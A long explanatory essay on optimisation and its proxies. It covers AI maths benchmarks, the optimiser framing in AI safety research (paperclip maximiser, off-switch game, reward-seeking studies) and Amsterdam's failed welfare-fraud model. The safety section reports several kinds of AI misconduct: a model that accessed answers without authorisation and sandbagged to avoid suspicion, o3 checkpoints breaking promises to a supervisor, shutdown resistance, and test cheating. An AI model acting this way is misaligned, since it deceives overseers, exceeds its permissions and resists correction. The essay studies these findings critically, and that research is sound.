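Pierce's complaint is still the best argument for shared tests. Before they existed, a laboratory could demonstrate its system on examples that suited it, and a sceptic had no simple way to check. A common test exposes weak methods, whoever invented them, and can also show that an unpopular method works. In 2012, when most computer vision researchers preferred other techniques to neural networks, a neural network from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, in which systems label photographs and may offer five guesses for each. It failed on 15.3% of the photographs, and the next best entry failed on 26.2%. The field turned to neural networks within a few years, which might have taken far longer if the Toronto group had reported its results without a shared test.

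Benchmarks can expose problems that average scores hide. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled a set of faces balanced by sex and skin type, and used it to test commercial software that guesses a person's sex. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They made their case with a dataset, a metric and a table of named companies, much as DARPA had done with speech.

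This defence works against anyone who wants to stop measuring, but few critics want that. It is less useful for deciding which measurements a field should value. A new benchmark can draw attention to a neglected group only after someone has thought of the group and found a way to score the result. Some aims are much harder to score, and in 2026 mathematicians began to argue that this was true of their own.

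### Famous mathematical problems as a benchmark

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

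The medallists' reasoning resembles the automated help desk example. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it required new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook, so understanding grew along with the number of solved problems. A company that announces AI solutions in quick succession can raise that number while leaving no time to isolate the new ideas, credit earlier work or write a proper account. The medallists warn that mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". This is a forecast, since they give no measurements of lost understanding.

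Competition explains much of the companies' interest. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that they are racing to solve the best-known problems to demonstrate what their models can do. Tao, who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier, wrote that companies cared increasingly about the race and less about the technology's value to society.

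In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He explains that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He places himself in the second group, whose temperament the letter seems to call wrong. If he is right, solving problems is the goal for part of the profession, not merely a proxy for understanding.

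Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not digested. Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but the examples are fair. They address concerns about using results that nobody fully understands better than they address concerns about how students will learn.

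Other replies put some of the blame on mathematicians. In the second response that Proofs and Prompts published, the postdoctoral researcher Levent Doğan points out that universities have judged mathematicians by their publication lists for decades, and finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians chose the Millennium problems and set a prize for each. The AI companies therefore adopted a measure of success that the profession had already made famous.

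In *A beginning for mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) accepts that theorems are an incomplete measure of what mathematicians value. If the goal were simply to prove theorems, he writes, a computer could list them mechanically from the axioms. But he disagrees with the medallists about the remedy. They say much depends on the people who control AI, while Litt thinks the basic issue is the technology, whatever the companies do. He thinks universities must change because producing mathematical text no longer requires anyone to understand it.

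Someone still has to do the work that the benchmark does not count. Mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology complained that they were checking and correcting AI results without pay or credit. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event there after the complaint, and that its research leader Dan Roberts said the company wanted more exchange with mathematicians. In October, the company also promised money, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had founded the month before, replied that they "did not ask for this work to be done". A donation might pay for some of the checking, but it does not give OpenAI a reason to choose a different benchmark or universities a reason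 to stop counting papers.

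## Safety research built on the idea of AI as an optimiser

Many AI safety researchers worry about systems that would be harder to correct than a bad benchmark, which researchers can replace, or an automated help desk, which a company can switch off once customers complain. A sufficiently capable system might resist any change to its objective, because the change would lower its score on the objective it already has. This worry comes from applying the standard theory of rational choice to machines.

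### From rational choice to the paperclip maximiser

In expected utility theory, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. To judge an action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest total. Economists use the theory to describe consistent choices. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook since 1995, presents it as a design for machines. For a long time, AI researchers assumed that machines were better if they were better at maximising expected utility.

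In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a goal-seeking AI would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. Whatever its goal, it could usually achieve more by staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. It would therefore have a reason to protect itself even if nobody had programmed it to. Stuart Russell later illustrated this with a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

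The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration in 2003. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The machine isn't hostile to people, but its objective counts only paperclips. Bostrom later called the general pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. The paperclip example works only if the machine has a single goal, keeps it, and pursues it without limit, which can easily be true of the textbook agent but may not be true of a trained model.

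In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticised the approach his own textbook had taught, in which people specify a fixed objective and build machines to optimise it. He called this the standard model. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so he expected machines built this way to do more damage as they became more capable. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

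Concern about controlling intelligent machines is older than the idea of AI as an optimiser. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing considered keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The optimiser framing gave researchers a reason to expect machines to resist this kind of control, and a way to study the problem mathematically.

### The research questions that followed

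If the danger lies in a badly specified objective, one response is to have machines learn the objective from people. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. The software learned to predict these judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Companies later adapted this method, which safety researchers had helped to develop, to train commercial chatbots.

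Another line of research concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept being switched off and otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this approach produces at best a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, and so has no positive reason to leave the switch alone.

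In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a second optimiser. The training software, which they call the base optimiser, searches for parameters that give a low loss or a high reward. The resulting model could learn to run a search of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser. Some models do not search, such as an image classifier that turns a picture into a label without comparing plans. Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's objective match the one used in training.

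A well-known experiment shows how a mismatch can arise, although the agent in it was not necessarily a mesa-optimiser. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right, a habit that its perfect training score had not revealed.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approached corrigibility by making a robot uncertain about its objective. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

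Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the human, and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Switching itself off gives 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore leaves the off switch working, because the human's choice gives it information it lacks.

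Waiting helps the robot only because the human's choice depends on the action's value. If a random fault cut the power half the time regardless of that value, waiting would have an expected value of −1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

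The robot has less reason to wait if it is more confident or if the human is less reliable. The table gives the expected value of each choice for the robot above and for a more confident one.

| Robot's belief about the action | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
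| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The confident robot should ignore a human who is right 90% of the time, because most of that person's mistakes would stop a good action. It should wait for the human's decision only if the human is right more than about 98% of the time, while the threshold for the uncertain robot is 57%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the sensible example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident robot would also deny an off switch to a competent adult.

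In the researchers' simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The robot's decision also depends on the probabilities it starts with. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance first selects the action's value from a probability distribution. If the robot's starting distribution rules out harm, it calculates no benefit from waiting, however harmful the action really is.

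The game's larger omission is disagreement between people. It has one human with one settled utility function, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this human could represent the whole human race. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person who holds the switch and −20 to a neighbour. The person lets it go ahead, and the robot concludes that the action is good. The game doesn't cover who should hold the switch, or whether a company would sell a robot that keeps stopping to ask.

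Omohundro and Bostrom published their arguments years before most of the technical work, which suggests that the framing helped to create this research programme. Funding also mattered, and the funders of *The Off-Switch Game* included the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, both of which already considered advanced AI a serious risk. But the framing had influenced at least one donor, Elon Musk, who publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research early the next year.

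### Reward as a cause, not a goal

The main objection to this research is that a system produced by optimisation need not be an optimiser. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) applies this objection to reinforcement learning. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, if its trainers reward it for eating pizza, it would rather have the reward than the pizza.

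Turner argues that common training methods do not generally produce such agents. These methods increase the probability of whatever the model did before a high reward. The reward changes the model's parameters, but the model does not have to represent the reward or aim for it. The agent that ran to the right fits this account well, because it had learned a habit that worked in training.

This is a good reason not to assume that models seek reward, but it doesn't prove that they never will. Training may reinforce thinking about the grader, the automated process that assigns the reward, if that thinking leads to better scores.

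Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, allow for both possibilities. They describe a model as a collection of patterns that influence its actions and spread if they cause behaviour that training favours. One such pattern might be a motivation to get reward, and another might be a motivation to close every open bracket. A model can have many such motivations without having a coherent long-term goal.

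Some reinforcement-learning researchers also question the underlying theory. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list among the field's dogmas the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal. They also criticise treating learning as a search for a solution, when it could be continual adaptation. A researcher who thinks of learning as adaptation has less reason to ask what final objective a system will settle on.

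Another objection applies specifically to language models. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Janus, argued that a model trained to predict text resembles a simulator that can produce many characters. Given the start of a crime story, it can continue as the detective or as the murderer. Each character may have goals, but the model has no preference between the characters. A chatbot that threatens its user may therefore be continuing a story about a threatening robot. On this view, researchers should study what brings out each character, and developers can try to train the model to keep to one.

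The simulator account fits best when a model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning also rewards the model for getting results, and companies have greatly increased their use of it. A character that consistently earns high scores may become more common even if it was rare in the training text.

### Testing whether models seek reward

As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, researchers from OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

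Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They counted it as reward-seeking if each copy wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

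Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training, so the shift towards the grader is unlikely to have come simply from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better. The shift was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some of the other tests.

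The researchers then tested a choice that matters more than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
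|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before this training, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. The 9% rate is more informative because it suggests the late checkpoint would mostly keep its word if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that tempted models to falsify regulatory reports.

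These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward. However, Højmark and colleagues do not try to establish whether a model values reward for its own sake or pursues it for another reason, so they use a broader definition than Turner does. The results also fit Turner's account of training, in which reasoning about the grader would become more common because it had led to high scores.

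Other evidence of such reasoning comes from OpenAI, which reported in a 2026 post about o3 and newer models that reasoning about matters such as evaluation increased during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

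The o3 study's main weakness is that it covers a single training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks. In an early attempt to extend it, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker.

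Alexander Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, takes a stronger view. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which he distinguishes from reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent was hacking its reward, but Meinke notes that it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model that decides not to cheat only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

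Meinke worries most about models that behave well for this reason, because they may behave badly once they expect no grader, or a weak one. He is right to warn that ordinary tests can miss this. But the evidence is weaker than the word "convergently" suggests, because the o3 result comes from a single run and the result on Olmo 3 was negative.

### How training could spread reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if no one rewards it directly. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts succeed 70% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its success rate divided by the overall success rate. The overall rate starts at 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52, so the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises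 to 0.07 ÷ 0.52, or about 13%, after one round and to 76% after ten.

Biologists use the Price equation to describe this kind of selection. For a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, the equation gives the change in its average level as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small artificial system, the researchers based rewards on the quality of an action and gave some actions a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when it correlated negatively.

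Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The simple model above suggests why. If the ten rounds are spread over ten kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind is reinforced only once, and its share on that task rises from 10% to 13%. Thinking about the grader helps with all ten kinds, so it is reinforced in every round and its share still reaches 76%.

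*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very rare at first. This would be awkward for developers, who often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks. But both conclusions depend on how much an AI model gains by thinking about its grader, and that gain may be small when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want.

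Researchers in this line of work keep the idea of optimisation but apply it mainly to the training process. They study which habits training makes more common, which does not require the model to have one overall goal. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends this change of vocabulary. He argues that the current language for describing models is probably holding back alignment research, and that better terms would correspond more closely to what happens in training. His essay is a proposal whose benefits have not yet been shown, but it is a rare case of a safety researcher treating the field's framing as a practical obstacle.

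### Failures without a consistent goal

Models may also fail without consistently pursuing any goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this idea by separating a model's consistent errors (bias) from its inconsistent ones (variance).

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, while another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers define incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Bias would dominate if a model consistently pursued the wrong objective, whereas failures caused mostly by variance would be more like industrial accidents.

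They found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, even after allowing for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in an artificial setting variance came to dominate as models grew. This counts against the idea that more capable models automatically become more like the textbook agent. It also gives researchers a reason to work on reliability, which tends to get little attention in discussions of paperclip maximisers.

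Incoherence, however, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise because the model has improved. If the squared bias falls from 90 to 10 while the variance stays at 10, incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, although the answers are no more scattered than before. The measure also can't detect a model that answers correctly only because it expects a grader to check, since those answers contain no error. The findings on incoherence and on reward-seeking can therefore both be right, because a model might often fail haphazardly on long tasks and still adjust its behaviour to please a grader.

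### Which parts of the framing fit today's models

The best-supported claim in the optimiser framing is that training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody intended. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The boat from 2016 and a 2026 model that exploits hidden tests are very different systems, but the optimiser framing would have led engineers to look for the same kind of problem in both.

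Some evidence also supports Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, at least within a single task. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish report in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* that some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished work, much like the robot that has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. A strong habit of finishing tasks could produce this behaviour without any lasting desire to survive.

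The evidence does not support treating today's models as paperclip maximisers, with one fixed goal that governs everything they do. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two open models on a large set of coding tasks that were easy to cheat on, to see what else they would learn. The models learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned. More capable models could turn out differently, and Bostrom's argument was about machines far more capable than those that existed when he made it. But the paperclip maximiser should not be the default explanation when a current model misbehaves.

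Even the best of these experiments don't settle whose wishes a model should follow. In the o3 study, OpenAI's leadership stands in for the developer, and the researchers count a model as misaligned if it follows the grader against the leadership's wishes. That is reasonable for a study of whether developers can control their models, but a model could pass every such test and still serve its developer at the expense of its users or other people it affects.

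## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model to select welfare applications for investigation. A council representing welfare recipients had a formal say in the project and asked the city to stop it. Officials continued, largely because they treated the council's objections as a problem of bias, which they expected they could measure and reduce.

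Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model, called Smart Check, and results from real applications. They tell the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and set out their calculations in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

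The city was looking for welfare fraud long before it had a model. Until 2007 its policy was to visit every applicant's home, and it also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The optimiser framing therefore offered a new way to pursue an existing priority, with fewer investigations and a higher share of them finding something wrong. Much of the concern with fairness came from a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

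### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer a suspicious one for investigation. Investigators may then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

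Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. It scored each application on how much it deserved investigation and flagged those above 0.56. In the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, the city presented it as a tool to help staff (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*). One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

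The score depended on 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that learns how much each variable should raise or lower the score and adds up those amounts. This lets officials see why an application scored highly.

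Amsterdam trained its welfare-fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned to predict which cases investigators had considered worth investigating. That judgement is only a proxy for wrongdoing, and the city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The data also left out everyone caseworkers had never referred. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

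### How the city measured and reduced bias

The city tested whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. There are several ways to count such mistakes, and Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
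| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last: a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The city decided to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a reasonable choice, but a political one, and elected councillors had little part in it. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

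The measures conflict because the share of applications that were labelled differs between the groups. The figures in the table imply that it was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose a new model correctly flagged 60% of the labelled applications in each group and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. Out of 100 Dutch applications, it would flag about 28 correctly and 16 wrongly. Out of 100 non-Dutch applications, it would flag 36 correctly and 12 wrongly. So 36% of the flags on Dutch applications would be wrong, compared with 25% on non-Dutch ones, even though the model had the same error rates for both groups.

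A poor model can sometimes improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it describes it as a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But when the groups differ in this way, any model that ever flags people wrongly will be unequal on at least one of the four measures. The difference between the groups may be partly due to bias, since it comes from the investigators' judgements.

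The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, making some cases count more than others. If 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases carry the label, a common version of the method counts each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, and swaps these weights for unlabelled cases. Both groups then have a weighted total of 50 labelled cases in every 100, so variables that merely hint at nationality become less useful for predicting the label.

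After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. Internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the project could continue "because it was fair".

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equality between two broad groups could hide discrimination within them, for instance against migrant women. If the city corrected that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Lighthouse Reports found such a problem with full-time parents. The original model wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and reweighting widened the gap.

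### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| Who screened the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
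| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, but chance could explain part of that gap. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The city called its own bias analysis inconclusive, which seems reasonable.

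Accounts of the model's accuracy in the pilot disagree. The journalists report that it led to more investigations, although the aim was to reduce them, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city's project summary on Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Neither comparison is very reliable because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there were no current caseworker results to compare it with.

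Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, so the savings from a working model would soon have covered the cost. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council backed his decision the following April.

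### Whether to score applicants at all

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had reached the same conclusion in March 2022, two months before tests showed that the original model was biased against migrants. Its members objected to particular variables, such as year of birth, and to the whole idea of the model. They wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. This objection would apply even to a perfectly fair and accurate model, because it would still process the data of every applicant.

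The developers removed variables that might discriminate and took more care to show they were using personal data responsibly. These were real concessions, but they addressed only the part of the council's advice that could improve the model. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (Openresearch.amsterdam) later cited the council's "valuable input" on the design and use of Smart Check without mentioning that the council had asked the city to stop. The separate project summary does report the council's advice in full.

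The clearest effect of the optimiser framing in Amsterdam was that the developers could address an objection to a variable by changing the model, but could address an objection to scoring people only by stopping. De Koning thought the council would never have approved and that there was "too much emotion" in the group. But its members had practical alternatives. They and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the need to document every change in a recipient's circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. Some of this was beyond the city's control, as national law obliges Dutch municipalities to punish violations.

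Similar opposition exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of how benefit recipients view the use of AI in welfare decisions. In the study, measures such as a right of appeal increased trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic rejection of the idea.

Groot Wassink's decision gave the council the outcome it wanted, but not for the council's main reason. He stopped Smart Check because it might discriminate, which left open whether the city should score applicants with a model that doesn't discriminate. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that Amsterdam had still not settled questions such as what kind of profiling is justified.

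### Cost as a proxy for illness

Sometimes a better target does solve much of the problem. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health-care providers used to select patients for extra help with complex needs. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so providers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

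Obermeyer and colleagues trained models with different targets on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The study's two better-known figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation, although *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* presents them as the effect of replacing the proxy. The commercial algorithm automatically selected a group that was 17.7% Black. The researchers then swapped healthier white patients in that group for sicker Black patients outside it until the two races were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. Changing the target raised the share much less. The study also covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in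 healthcare* points out.

Amsterdam had no equally obvious replacement for its label. A hospital can count chronic conditions from medical records, but the city usually learned that an application was incorrect only by investigating it. A patient selected by mistake also receives unnecessary help, while a welfare applicant selected by mistake may be visited by an investigator. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That algorithm would also use personal data to make predictions about individuals, but its mistakes would do much less harm.

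### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that such systems have more fundamental problems than poor design. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict outcomes for individuals and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. Their examples include tools that score criminal defendants, job applicants and families reported to child protection services.

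They raise seven objections. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because a judge can know that someone is likely to miss a court date without knowing whether jail or a bus ticket would help. The measurable target often differs from what officials care about. The people in the training data differ from those the system will assess. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Adjusting the algorithm can't remove inequalities that arise elsewhere. People find it difficult to contest a decision based on a score. Finally, people may change their behaviour to get a better score, as Goodhart's law suggests.

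Wang and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers, because the seven objections undermine the usual claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. They do not rule out every use of the systems.

Several of the objections fit Smart Check closely. Its label was subjective, the people in its training data did not resemble ordinary applicants, and reweighting did not produce lasting equality. The objection about unpredictable futures fits less well, because an application is already correct or incorrect when the city receives it. De Zwart's complaint that the city was judging future behaviour it could not predict is therefore one of his weaker arguments.

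*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that developers ask early on whether a predictive task is legitimate and whether the data measure what they are supposed to measure. In Amsterdam, these questions might have exposed the weak label before the city spent years on the model. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud than to apply "some optimization on top" afterwards.

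### Caseworkers are biased too

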